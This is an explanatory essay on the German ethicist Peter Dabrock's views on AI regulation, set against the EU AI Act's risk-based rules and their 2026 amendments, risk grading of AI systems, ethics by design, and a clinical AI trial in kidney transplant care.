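# Peter Dabrock on AI regulation and the EU AI Act

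## Who Peter Dabrock is and what the EU AI Act does

Peter Dabrock (born 1964) is a German Protestant theologian and professor of ethics at Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU). From 2016 to 2020 he chaired the German Ethics Council, the independent expert body that advises Germany's government and parliament on ethical questions, mainly in medicine and the life sciences. Since at least 2017 he has also written and spoken regularly about artificial intelligence, including how the state should regulate it, mostly in German.

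The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for others based on the harm they could cause, and leaves the rest largely alone. It entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. In July 2026 the EU amended it for the first time, mainly to postpone its most demanding part.

### Posts and ties to industry

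Dabrock came to AI from bioethics. His university profile, FAU's *Prof. Dr. Peter Dabrock*, lists a junior professorship in bioethics at Marburg from 2002 to 2008, a professorship in social ethics there until 2010, and the Erlangen chair since then. He sat on the ethics committee of the German Medical Association from 2004 to 2013 and on the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, from 2011 to 2016. He left the European group about five years before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. He is also an honorary pastor of the Lutheran church in Bavaria.

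In 2017 Dabrock became the first theologian to join acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, as a full member, and in 2022 the academy elected him to its executive board. Its *Executive Board* page still listed him in November 2026, along with his professorship and his co-editorship of the journal *Zeitschrift für Evangelische Ethik*.

Dabrock held two other roles in April 2024, but it is unclear whether he still holds them. The university's AI portal, in its entry *Prof. Dr. Peter Dabrock*, then listed him as a member of Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts from research, business and society, and of the AI ethics advisory panel at the software company SAP. The acatech page mentions neither role under his name, although it lists Plattform posts for two of his fellow board members. He may therefore have left the Plattform, but the omission is weak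 evidence because his entry is only three lines long.

Dabrock's clearest tie to industry is SAP's AI ethics advisory panel. TDWI's *SAP Creates Ethics Advisory Panel for AI* (2018) lists him among its first five members, along with Henning Kagermann, then chairman of acatech's board of trustees. SAP set up the panel alongside guiding principles for its AI products, so Dabrock was advising a company that sells the kind of system a regulator would want to control.

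His link to business through acatech is looser, but it is built into the academy's structure. One president represents science and another represents industry, and acatech (2026) describes them as embodying an alliance between the two. Siegfried Russwurm, the industry president since April 2026, also chairs the supervisory board of the steelmaker thyssenkrupp. Claudia Eckert, the science president, has co-chaired Plattform Lernende Systeme since July 2025. Because acatech and the Plattform share a leader, his standing in each does not amount to two independent endorsements.

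This matters particularly for his claim that ethics and commercial success can go together, because he has made that claim among people with a stake in it being true, though it doesn't refute any of his arguments.

### His texts on AI, 2017 to 2026

FAU's publication list runs to hundreds of entries, and the pandemic fills most of the press work from 2020 and 2021. These are the main texts on AI and the data it depends on:

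- **2017, interview (to judge by its quoted headline):** "Wir brauchen einen Masterplan" ("We need a master plan"), in the magazine *Fraktion direkt*.
- **2018, guest article with one co-author:** "Verantwortung statt Tempo" ("Responsibility instead of speed"), in the business daily *Handelsblatt*.
- **February 2020, talk, alone:** "How to Put the Data Subject's Sovereignty into Practice", a keynote at a conference on AI, ethics and society in New York.
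- **2020, co-written paper:** in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, "A Primer on an Ethics of AI based decision support systems in the clinic".
- **23 February 2021, talk, alone:** "Ethik – Hemmschuh oder Erfolgsfaktor für 'KI ist jetzt!'?" ("Ethics: drag or success factor for 'AI is now!'?"), the closing speech at a Plattform Lernende Systeme conference.
- **2021, contribution to a white paper, under his name alone:** "Schwierigkeit der Operationalisierung des Kritikalitätskonzepts" ("The difficulty of making the concept of criticality operational"), two pages inside a longer Plattform text.
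- **2021, co-written paper:** "Data sovereignty: A review", in *Big Data & Society*.
- **2022, journal article, alone:** "Prüft aber alles und das Gute behaltet!" ("But test everything and keep what is good!"), on the theology and ethics of AI.
- **2023, guest article, alone:** "So lässt sich ChatGPT verantworten" ("How to use ChatGPT responsibly"), in *Der Spiegel*.
- **2023, short statement, alone:** "Warum eine verantwortliche Gestaltung von Sprachmodellen nottut" ("Why language models need responsible design"), on the Plattform's website.
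- **2024, co-written chapter:** "Meaningful human control in shared medical decision making".
- **2026, co-written paper:** "Ethical perspectives on AI Agents and Agentic AI", in *AI and Ethics*.
- **2026, co-written acatech report:** "Mensch und Gesellschaft in der digitalen Transformation" ("People and society in the digital transformation").

None of his publications from these ten years has the AI Act in its title. Most of the pieces in which he gives a general audience his own views on regulating AI date from 2021 to 2023, when the Act was still a draft or had not yet been drafted. His later work on AI is mostly co-written and mostly about medicine.

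The list also contains collective positions that other bodies issued, such as the Ethics Council's 2017 opinion on big data and health. The council's major opinion on AI, *Mensch und Maschine*, came out in March 2023, three years after Dabrock had left, so it is not evidence of his views.

### How the AI Act works

*What the AI Act means for companies*, from the German standards institute DIN, briefly gives the usual reasons for a separate AI law, which are that people find it hard to follow how an algorithm reached its solution and that the algorithm does not take into account whether that solution respects particular values.

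The EU chose a risk-based method. At an early 2026 briefing by the Science Media Center, a German service that puts journalists in touch with researchers, the Vienna law professor Christiane Wendehorst explained that the law regulates strictly where the risk to fundamental rights, health or safety is high, and with restraint where it is low. The Act's other mechanisms come from product-safety law. It treats an AI system much like a lift or a toy, which the maker has to check before selling it.

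The EU AI Act is usually described as having four tiers. The first consists of banned practices. Schimunek, in *Wie die EU KI regulieren sollte*, gives the standard example of social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour and then treating them worse for it. The second tier covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The third carries only transparency duties, such as requiring a chatbot's provider to make sure users know they are talking to a machine. Everything else, such as a spam filter, faces almost no new obligations.

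The law firm Heuking (2026) describes two kinds of high-risk systems. The first are stand-alone systems used in sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and access to essential services. The second are safety components of products that EU law already covers, or are such products themselves. A provider may argue that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for example if it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exception does not apply if the system profiles people.

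Under Articles 9 to 15, the provider of the hiring software must manage risks over the system's whole life, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation and build in automatic logs. The provider must also supply instructions, design the system so that a person can oversee and override it, and make it adequately accurate and secure. Before selling the software, the provider must assess whether it meets these requirements. For most Annex III uses, providers do this themselves, with no outside inspector.

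The employer that buys the software (a "deployer" in the Act) also has duties. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. Public bodies and some private ones must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

General-purpose AI models fit poorly into this scheme, because a large language model has no single use to grade for risk. The Commission's draft predated ChatGPT, and Wendehorst said at the briefing that legislators then patched it in a makeshift way. They added a separate chapter for these models. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.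 Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

National authorities enforce the bans, the high-risk rules and the transparency duties, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Fines for a forbidden practice can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Fines for most other breaches can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent.

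One weakness of the Act is its definition of "AI system", on which the rest of the law depends. Wendehorst called the definition completely unclear and thought the Commission's guidelines had made it worse. Patrick Glauner, a computer scientist at the same briefing, had worked on a legal commentary with twenty to thirty pages on those few lines. The two disagreed about how far the Act deserves its reputation for stifling innovation.

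### What applies in December 2026

The Commission proposed a simplification package, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", in November 2025. It is now law: Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act and regards the delay for high-risk systems as the change with the largest consequences. With those amendments the timetable looks like this:

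| Date | Rules that start to apply | Date before the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans, including social scoring | unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling users about a chatbot | unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material | new |
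| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products | 2 August 2027 |

The two new bans are only days old. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives their wording and date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, which also confirms the 2027 date for Annex III systems. The August 2026 start date for the transparency rules did not change, but Addleshaw Goddard (2026) lists a longer grace period among the omnibus's changes, so some providers have had more time.

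The Act's high-risk rules, which are what most people mean by regulating AI by risk, do not bind anyone yet. An employer can use applicant-ranking software today without meeting any of the high-risk duties, though data-protection and anti-discrimination law still apply. The deadline moved back sixteen months for stand-alone systems and twelve months for systems in products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies should have the technical standards and guidelines before the requirements take effect. That is a fair reason, since a duty to be "sufficiently accurate" means little until someone has specified how to measure accuracy. But the delay also means that nobody can say from experience whether the high-risk rules work.

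The omnibus changed some duties as well as the dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. Addleshaw Goddard also reports changes to the rules on AI literacy and on registering high-risk systems, and more exemptions for companies somewhat above the small-business threshold. A second notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, states that the amended Act keeps its risk-based rules. A separate omnibus, which would amend the General Data Protection Regulation and other digital laws, was still going through the legislative process at the start of July 2026.

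Germany missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming its authorities under the Act. Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* attributes the delay to the collapse of the governing coalition at the end of 2024. A ministry draft from September 2025 would make the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, the central authority, while existing sector regulators would keep their own fields. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at Frankfurt (Oder), welcomed the single point of contact for companies but objected that the draft gives oversight of biometrics, policing, justice and elections to a new chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur. He said the Act assigns those areas to data-protection authorities and warned that the draft may therefore breach EU law. In early 2026 the government had still not published a bill.

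## Regulating AI by risk, and the difficulty of measuring risk

A law that imposes stricter duties on riskier AI systems needs a way to tell how risky a system is. German policy papers call this level of risk criticality (*Kritikalität*), and Dabrock's most detailed remarks on risk-based regulation are about whether it can be measured. They appeared in a November 2021 white paper from Plattform Lernende Systeme, seven months after the Commission published its draft of the AI Act and while the European Parliament and the Council were still debating it.

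### What criticality measures

In *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, Heesen, Müller-Quade, Wrobel and twelve co-authors, including Dabrock, define criticality as a measure of the dangers that could arise from using an AI system in a specific setting. They equate it with what the Commission calls "risk". The higher the criticality, the more regulation the system needs, up to a ban on using it in that setting.

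Criticality depends on the possibility and extent of harm to human life or other important legal interests, such as freedom from discrimination, and on how much freedom people have to avoid, adjust or undo what the system does. It is high when the potential harm is great and people have little of this freedom. A mistaken online order has low criticality because the customer can send it back. A malfunction in a car's safety system has high criticality because it can cause a death, which nobody can reverse.

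Probability is the part of risk that is hard to measure. Werner Damm, a researcher at Oldenburg who contributed to the white paper, explains that no reliable method exists for determining how often a learning system will misclassify something. The authors therefore use proxies: how many people use the system and how often, how long a dangerous situation lasts, and how easily someone can stop it, which gets harder when the system passes its errors on to other systems.

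The Commission's draft contained criteria for the freedom dimension, such as dependence, vulnerability, reversibility and access to legal remedies. Heesen and colleagues wanted to add whether people can opt out or change the settings, whether they understand enough to do so in practice, and whether they can switch to a competing provider.

They also disagreed with the Commission about how to apply the criteria. The draft listed areas in which systems would always count as high-risk. The white paper favored judging each system case by case, since the same software can be harmless in one setting and highly critical in another. The final Act kept the list, now Annex III, but added the exception for systems that pose no significant risk.

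In their subtitle, the authors call criticality a necessary but not sufficient building block of trustworthiness. They consider it necessary because an assessment before use can prevent harm, whereas people already harmed often lack the expertise and resources to deal with it. It isn't sufficient because a grade reduces a complicated system to a single level, and because many harms are hard to foresee, especially if the system keeps learning in use. The authors therefore also want complaint procedures, consumer protection and liability rules, all settled before the system goes into operation.

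### Dabrock's own argument

In the second half of the white paper, individual members answer questions under their own names. Dabrock is much less enthusiastic about criticality in his two pages than in the text he co-signed, which describes it as a promising solution.

Dabrock starts from a point the paper concedes, that a system's criticality changes with its setting and with what it has learned since it was last assessed. If both keep changing, he sees two options for regulators. They can try to keep up, but that requires rules so detailed that they are bound to obstruct innovation. Or they can rely mainly on liability and consumer-protection law after the fact, with standards that give people control over data about them. The second option leaves little use for criticality. Dabrock accepts it as a rough first check on whether a system is technically robust and suits its field, but questions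 whether it can contribute anything more to trustworthiness.

His second answer is that criticality can at best be assessed in advance, for one field, and in static, purely technical terms. He writes that people like to claim it can be established dynamically and in context, both before and after deployment. If legislators treat the technical assessment as a judgment of the system's overall trustworthiness, and perhaps issue certificates based on it, he thinks they create a false sense of security, because real security would also require non-technical measures. Criticality would then "promise more than it can deliver", and the people whose data the system processes would suffer.

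To the last question, how detailed the categories should be, Dabrock replies that it depends on their purpose. For checking technical robustness in advance, he welcomes any amount of detail. After deployment, he cares about whether people can quickly check and control the use of their data, if necessary through a data trustee, and whether liability law works well enough to keep responsibility from being lost among everyone involved. He thinks a criticality grade cannot provide these safeguards.

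The diagnosis is more convincing than the dilemma, because regulators have an option between constant re-grading and waiting for damage. They can grade a system once, require the provider to monitor it, and demand a new assessment after a substantial change. The Commission's draft already contained monitoring duties, and the final Act works roughly this way, though it still depends on someone noticing the change.

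His remedy also has a gap. Control over personal data helps people whose data a company has misused, but a job applicant can agree to every use of her data and still miss out on a job because of a biased ranking. She would then have to rely on liability law, and she might struggle to prove that the ranking was biased.

The final Act is somewhat closer to Dabrock's position than the 2021 draft, which gave affected people no right of complaint. Article 85 lets them complain to a market-surveillance authority, and Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation when a decision that significantly affects them is based on the output of most kinds of system listed in Annex III. Neither article entitles them to compensation.

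These two pages come closest to a verdict on the Act's structure in Dabrock's traceable writing, and even here he never names the Act. He criticises criticality, which he and his co-authors equate with the Commission's method, but saying that he opposed the draft would overstate his position. No statement by him on specific duties in the final law, such as human oversight of high-risk systems, has been found, though an interview in the church press or on German radio may contain one.

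### The 2023 essay on language models

Two years later, the law was still unfinished and ChatGPT had arrived. In *Why a responsible design of language models is needed*, a short solo piece from 2023, Dabrock asks questions a risk regulator has to ask, though he doesn't mention the Act. Do these systems cause unacceptable harm, and to everyone or only to certain groups? Is the harm permanent, irreversible, very deep or mild, and is it material? He also asks whether language models are a problem almost regardless of their use, or only in certain settings, such as automatic medical diagnosis. He writes that the answer depends on how the technology develops and how deeply each application intervenes.

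Much of this restates the 2021 scale in plainer words, but he adds a concern about harms that no single application causes. He worries that people will stop practising independent writing, which he thinks helps to form a self-aware personality. He also foresees a new inequality in which wealthier readers still get texts by humans while everyone else gets ChatGPT's "literary crumbs". A scale that grades one use at a time would miss both harms, because a single machine-written term paper does little harm.

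Dabrock wants developers to minimise bias, but holds that they cannot remove it completely and shouldn't try to, since biases also express attitudes towards life. He says people must keep checking whether a given bias is compatible with human dignity and human rights, and whether it promotes stigma or discrimination. If he's right, "free of bias" is not a usable legal standard, and somebody has to decide which biases are unacceptable.

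Dabrock proposes that society use explicit criteria and public participation to define a "corridor" of responsible use. He rejects a general ban because he thinks people are responsible for what they fail to do as well as what they do. As a basis for regulation, the proposal lacks detail. His criteria are little more specific than dignity and human rights, and he doesn't explain who would take part or what should happen when participants disagree.

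The English version of the essay ends with the line "This is how ChatGPT can be made responsible", which closely matches the headline of his guest article in *Der Spiegel* from the same year, "So lässt sich ChatGPT verantworten". The two pieces probably share an argument, but the headline alone is not enough evidence that he proposed anything further.

### One model, two uses

If a personnel office uses a language model to write invitations to the company's summer party, the Act places almost no duties on the office. The model's developer must meet the duties for general-purpose models, and the chatbot's provider must follow the transparency rules.

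In September the same office pastes in forty applications and asks the model which ten people to interview. The model hasn't changed, but its use now falls under employment in Annex III. The company can't claim the exception for harmless uses, because evaluating individuals from their personal data amounts to profiling. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the company will face the full set of duties. These may even include the provider's share, because under Article 25 anyone who turns a general system to a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. The company would then have to document and assess a hiring system, although it thought it had bought a writing aid. *AI Agents*, a guide by the law firm E+H, warns that personnel uses can fall into the high-risk category very quickly. If the office had only asked for letters to ten candidates a recruiter had already picked, it could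 probably have relied on the exception.

Dabrock's questions bring out things that the label "high-risk" leaves out:

- **Who is harmed?** The applicants, and some groups more than others if the model has absorbed a preference for certain names or careers.
- **How deeply?** A lost job can mean a lost income, while a clumsy party invitation costs nothing.
- **Can anyone reverse it?** Hardly, once the employer has filled the post. A rejected candidate may not even suspect an error, although the employer's duty to tell applicants about the system should help.

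The white paper's freedom dimension also takes into account that the recruiter can switch the tool off but the applicant can't. It distinguishes between cases that the Act classes together as high-risk, such as software that ranks candidates for a weekend job in a large city and software that ranks them for the only hospital in a region. A nurse whom the hospital's system rejects has nowhere else nearby to apply. On liability, Heesen and colleagues would normally let a contract between businesses pass responsibility to the user of a system, but they want exceptions for areas like hiring, where the law prohibits discrimination.

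None of this determines when the office should stop. A fixed legal class does, and it is harder to dispute, whereas a manager in a hurry could answer all of Dabrock's questions in her own favour.

### Whose values set the ranking

There is no agreed way to decide how many privacy violations are as serious as one physical injury. Anyone who ranks both kinds of harm on one scale has to assume an answer, and critics can fairly object that the term "high-risk" makes this disputed value judgement sound like a measurement.

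Much in the white paper supports this objection. Heesen and colleagues admit that society still has to find a widely acceptable way to weigh material against immaterial harm. In a footnote, they set aside the important question of whether it can be right to disadvantage some people to benefit society as a whole. Armin Grunwald, who then headed the German parliament's technology-assessment office, points out in his contribution that a risk is always a risk for someone, such as a particular group, region or industry.

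The best reply is that without the ranking, developers and buyers would still make these value judgements, but in private. A list in a statute is at least public, and a parliament can amend it. Heesen, a media ethicist at Tübingen, asks in her section of the white paper for assessors to state their normative requirements openly and argue out the conflicts between them. Dabrock's later call for participation supports a similar approach.

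This reply works well for Annex III itself, but it is much weaker for the exception that lets a provider decide its own product poses no significant risk. In that case the company is again making the value judgement, and Dabrock's warning about feigned security fully applies.

### Systems with no single use

Grading risk by context also requires knowing the context, and a general-purpose model can be used in many. The Act therefore sets separate duties for these models in addition to those for each application. Grading by context works tolerably in the hiring example because a person chose the task. AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions with little supervision, are harder to grade because they choose many of the steps themselves.

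Heuking (2025) gives the example of a travel-booking agent. Its purpose looks harmless, but it can pose significant risks if it can control a computer on its own. The firm concludes that the risk-based approach doesn't adequately cover the specific risks of agents.

The European Commission holds that the existing rules apply to AI agents. An agent that counts as a high-risk system will have to meet the high-risk requirements. A model's autonomy and tool use can also help determine whether it counts as a model with systemic risk, and the provider of such a model has to consider agentic use when managing its risks. Steptoe, another law firm, agrees that the Act's definitions are broad enough to cover agents, and says that an agent's risk class depends on its use and setting rather than on technical architecture alone.

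So the Act can apply to agents, but in practice someone has to know what an agent will do before they can classify it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't define "agent". According to the paper, a provider's basic task is to list everything the agent does in the outside world, where its data go, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. The paper also concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced.

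Dabrock made a similar argument in 2021 about systems that keep learning, but he concluded that regulators should rely on liability and data control. Under the Act as this paper interprets it, such an agent could not legally be sold for a high-risk use once the rules apply. Barring the sale protects people better if authorities can enforce it, because it applies before anyone gets hurt.

In their white paper, Heesen and colleagues want assessors to treat any combination of two or more AI systems as a new system and grade it again. An agent that calls on other AI services as it runs would need a new grade for every combination. The work would grow quickly, and the grading would become as fine-grained as Dabrock feared.

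His most recent work on the subject comes from ethics rather than law. In *Ethical perspectives on AI Agents and Agentic AI*, Hahn, Tretter and Dabrock (2026) examine agents in the light of established principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and accountability, and privacy. They use wide reflective equilibrium, a method of adjusting principles, judgements about cases and background theories until they fit together. They single out the broad agency of these systems, which affects human autonomy more and entangles people with technology more deeply than earlier AI did. They offer their analysis as a starting point for ethical reflection.

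The 2021 scale counts a loss of autonomy on the freedom side, regardless of the size of the possible harm. Someone who has given an AI agent access to her inbox, diary and bank account can switch it off in theory, but the white paper's test is whether she could do so in practice. If she depends on it, even an agent that only runs errands would score higher than its purpose suggests.

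## Ethics by design instead of correction afterwards

In ethics by design, developers settle ethical questions while they can still change what an AI system does, which data it learns from and whom it serves. A regulator grades the system only after it has been designed. Spiekermann, who advocates ethics by design, describes it in Deutsche Telekom's *Man must always have the last word* as value-based system design, in which people ask ethical questions very early in development.

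No text has been found in which Dabrock uses the term "ethics by design", though similar wording is common in the German debate around him. Germany's AI strategy uses the phrase "Ethics by, in and for Design", and a working group of Plattform Lernende Systeme under Jessica Heesen adopted it in a guideline. Dabrock comes closest in his 2023 essay on language models, where he writes that biased attitudes can enter "when programming, training, or using a language model" and "must be minimized as much as possible". Programming and training come before launch and use comes after it, so he wants ethical work both during development and later.

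In the essay's German title, Dabrock calls for *verantwortliche Gestaltung*, which becomes "responsible design" in the English version. *Gestaltung* is broader, closer to "shaping", and Dabrock expects individuals and society to do it, not only programmers.

### How it differs from compliance, codes and later review

The AI Act requires some of the same work as ethics by design, such as examining training data for bias. But a provider can fulfil every duty in the Act and still sell a tool that benefits nobody.

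A company's code of ethics covers all its products. SAP's (2022) policy, for example, sets rules for developing, deploying, using and selling AI, based on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. But somebody still has to work out what "fairness" requires of a particular piece of software. To do this, SAP (2023) requires a steering committee to assess high-risk uses before development can continue. At the time, SAP counted every use of generative AI as high-risk. The committee examines, among other things, automated decisions and possible harm to groups of people.

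Dabrock attended that year's meeting of SAP's ethics panel remotely. A fellow panelist, the philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, said afterwards that guiding principles are useless unless a company puts them into practice. She also said that SAP is willing to pause a project over ethical concerns. She made both statements on SAP's website as an adviser to the company, and SAP names no project that it stopped.

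Review after launch, through audits, complaints or lawsuits, has an advantage over ethics by design because reviewers can find out what a system did to actual people, which developers can only predict.

### The argument for acting early

Dabrock nowhere sets out the case for early ethical work step by step. Assembled from his texts, with the gaps filled in, it goes like this:

1. Design choices already favour some values and some people. (Dabrock states this himself, about bias in language models.)
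2. Late correction costs more than early correction, or fails. (He states something close to this, but only with co-authors and about digital technology in general.)
3. Developers can foresee enough to act early. (He doesn't state this. The argument needs it.)
4. Therefore ethical work belongs in development.

Dabrock and eight co-authors argue in *Mensch und Gesellschaft in der digitalen Transformation* (Neuberger, Bimmer et al., 2026) that earlier choices now constrain digital technology so heavily that real alternatives would take an immense effort. They add that undesirable developments on online platforms, including the lock-in of users, are hard to correct for the same reason. This is good evidence for the claim about late correction when it concerns infrastructure that millions of people depend on, but weaker evidence when it concerns a single product, since a company can sometimes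 fix a chatbot's bad answers with an overnight update.

The assumption about foresight is the most doubtful, and Dabrock himself has given reasons to question it. In his 2021 remarks on criticality, he argued that assessing a system in advance can cover little beyond its technical side. In 2026 he and his co-authors wrote that people can use digital technologies in so many ways that the real uses and consequences are hard to estimate. If so, developers can't settle the ethics of a system before anyone uses it.

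Developers can still foresee some harms, which is enough to support a more modest version of the argument. Neuberger and colleagues warn that medical training data cover women and some ethnic groups less well than other patients, so AI could worsen care for those groups. Before training a model, a developer can check for this gap by counting the patients from each group in the data.

### The 2026 acatech principles

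The same paper appeared in April 2026 in acatech's IMPULS series, where the authors, not the academy, are responsible for the content. They start by arguing that people make digitalisation with particular aims, and so can be asked what it is for. They reject the idea that it just happens and that society has to "get fit" for it. *Gestaltung* (shaping) here includes business models and laws as well as software. The authors warn against talking about "the" shaping of the digital transformation, because that hides who is doing it and why.

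They propose four principles: evidence, autonomy, power and the common good. Evidence means that decision-makers should use the best available knowledge, including that of citizens and companies, and should separate proven effects from open questions and value judgements. Research can improve value judgements but can't replace them.

Neuberger and colleagues base their view of autonomy on Kant's idea that people should set the rules they live under. Humans should therefore set the goals of so-called autonomous systems and be able to check that the systems keep to them. People must also have something left to decide. An automated credit check can violate this requirement if it seriously affects someone who can neither understand nor influence its basis.

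The principle on power targets the few companies, mostly American and Chinese, whose platforms and models everyone else has to adapt to. The authors ask what legitimacy these companies have. On the common good, they doubt that a plural society can agree on shared goals, so they want it to keep debating them in public, under fair rules.

These principles are too general for an engineer to build from, but the practical recommendations are more specific. They say that the state should use its buying power to favour software that meets criteria such as data protection and IT security, and that an independent body should publish regular progress reports. For AI in business, they call for companies to disclose the training data, the people involved in development and the purpose of the system. According to the text, an explanation that helps a developer improve a system may be of little use to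 a customer who wants to know whether to trust it.

The authors complain that people mostly justify digitalisation by efficiency or the fear of falling behind. They cite Dabrock's September 2025 article in *Die Zeit* for the view that such a defensive attitude isn't enough, and they want people to judge technology also by the good it could do.

In the paper, Neuberger and colleagues also take a position on the AI Act by name, which is rare in Dabrock's work. They list it among the laws that set minimum standards for digital services, call for consistent implementation, and describe the "digital omnibus" as an attempt to soften these laws. The AI part of the omnibus took effect three months later.

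### A risk score for failing kidney transplants

A clinical AI trial with Dabrock among its fourteen authors offers a more concrete case. About 57 per cent of people with a transplanted kidney eventually lose its function and then have to choose between dialysis, another transplant and palliative care. Guidelines recommend that doctors discuss this choice with them in good time. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction in kidney transplant care* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI risk score would prompt more of these conversations.

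The team recruited 76 patients with poor transplant function at the Charité hospital in Berlin and randomly assigned 40 to usual care. For the other 36, doctors could also open a score in the electronic patient record, starting three months into the trial. The score showed the risk of losing the transplant within 360 days, in green, yellow or red, along with the main factors behind that risk. A model trained on the records of more than 1,500 patients calculated the score from around 300 items of clinical data.

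Over twelve months, 14 of the 36 patients in the AI group (39 per cent) reported a conversation about their options, compared with 16 of the 40 in the control group (40 per cent). The researchers found no significant differences in medical outcomes, distress or shared decision-making either.

The model predicted well. Its AUC was 0.92, which means that it gave a patient who lost the transplant a higher risk than one who didn't about 92 per cent of the time. Only ten patients lost their transplants, though, so that figure is rough.

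Most likely, the doctors rarely looked at the score. One reported using it at every visit, and the others at between 0 and 30 per cent of visits. They said they lacked time, saw no immediate action to take based on it, had to open a separate tab and got no alert when a risk was high.

The trial was also too small to rule out a real effect. The team had planned for 122 patients and expected only 10 to 15 per cent of the control group to report a conversation. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 2.64, which is compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction.

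### What the designers could have known

Beforehand, the team consulted patient representatives on the study's design, trained the doctors, and left them free to ignore the score or show it to patients. They also considered alerts but decided against them, because several doctors thought the score was irrelevant to their daily work, which alerts might have disrupted. This was partly an ethical decision, since it protected the doctors' attention but risked a patient hearing about her prospects too late.

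The team learned only through use how rarely doctors would open the tab, and how many would hold these conversations without any AI. They knew that accurate prediction doesn't necessarily change what clinicians do, but couldn't tell how large the problem would be in their own clinic. Osmanodja and colleagues cite "When performance is not enough" for this point, a 2023 paper to which FAU lists Dabrock as a contributor. *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, a 2026 review, contains the same warning about transplant medicine in general.

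Alerts might not have solved it, because prompting a conversation is easier than improving a patient's health. Osmanodja and colleagues point to a cancer trial in which doctors received lists of high-risk patients, text-message prompts and weekly comparisons with their colleagues. These doctors held more conversations about serious illness, and patients received less systemic therapy in the last two weeks of life. But ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial* reports on a trial with 180 hospital patients in Chicago. In the intervention group, a risk score automatically triggered a visit from a kidney specialist, and this did not prevent a rise in creatinine, a marker of declining kidney function.

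Dabrock co-wrote two other papers on tools of this kind, the 2020 primer on the ethics of clinical decision support and a 2026 framework for governing medical AI that draws on actor-network theory. Under that theory, both people and objects shape outcomes. At the Berlin clinic, a score behind a tab and the same score in the middle of the doctor's notes would therefore count as two different interventions, which fits what happened.

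None of this tests ethics by design itself, because the trial had no comparison with a tool built without ethical advice.

### Developers without a mandate

Values conflict, and nobody elected the developers to settle the conflicts. In the kidney clinic, some doctors may consider it harmful to raise dialysis too early with a stable patient, while the patient might want to know. When the trial began, 48 per cent of respondents wanted to make the treatment decision themselves, 44 per cent to share it with the doctor and 8 per cent to leave it to the doctor, so any single default will be wrong for some patients.

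Developers can't abstain from such decisions, since leaving out an alert is a decision too. But they can let other people take part in the decision and revise it later. Neuberger and colleagues want democratically legitimate institutions to formulate the goals, with citizens and other affected groups involved. In a hospital, the designers could go further and have the system ask each patient how much she wants to hear, because she is the only person with a clear right to decide.

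That works for a tool with a few hundred identifiable patients, but much less well for a language model, where a handful of companies choose the defaults for users all over the world. For such models, Dabrock offers only a call for public participation, which he does not develop.

### Harms from later uses

Developers also can't take responsibility for uses that nobody has thought of yet. A score built to start conversations could later help an insurer set prices. Neuberger and colleagues see a related danger in health data and suggest a law restricting the use of such data to diagnosis, treatment and medical research. Good design alone can't enforce that limit on later holders of the data.

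Dabrock would hardly dispute this. In 2021 he put more trust in liability law and data control than in assessment before launch, and the 2026 paper calls for careful monitoring of real effects, especially unintended ones. He wants later correction as well as early ethics.

The concession narrows the argument. If society needs monitoring and liability anyway, the case for early work is strongest for harms that developers can foresee and nobody can undo. For example, a patient who starts dialysis as an emergency because no one planned for it can't go back and prepare.

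Later correction can also depend on early design. The figures on how often doctors used the kidney score are the doctors' own estimates, from a survey after the trial. In routine care, a count of how often anyone opens the tab could reveal the same problem within weeks, if the system had been built to record it.

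## Innovation and protection

Dabrock holds that protecting people helps innovation succeed in the long run, and that Europe does not have to choose between the two. He wrote his fullest argument for this with an economist in 2018, almost three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. It is more about data and online platforms than AI.

Dabrock was more careful about the link with profit in *Vieles ist segensreich und bietet Chancen* ("Much is a blessing and offers opportunities"), a joint interview from around the same time for the 2017 annual report of the Protestant welfare organisation Diakonie. Schiller asked him whether an ethical approach to digitalisation could be a market advantage worth money. Dabrock said he would see it the other way round. He thought an organisation should reinvent itself in a way that is transparent, involves people and serves them. If Diakonie did that,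 he was very optimistic that an economic effect would follow, and he saw nothing wrong with that.

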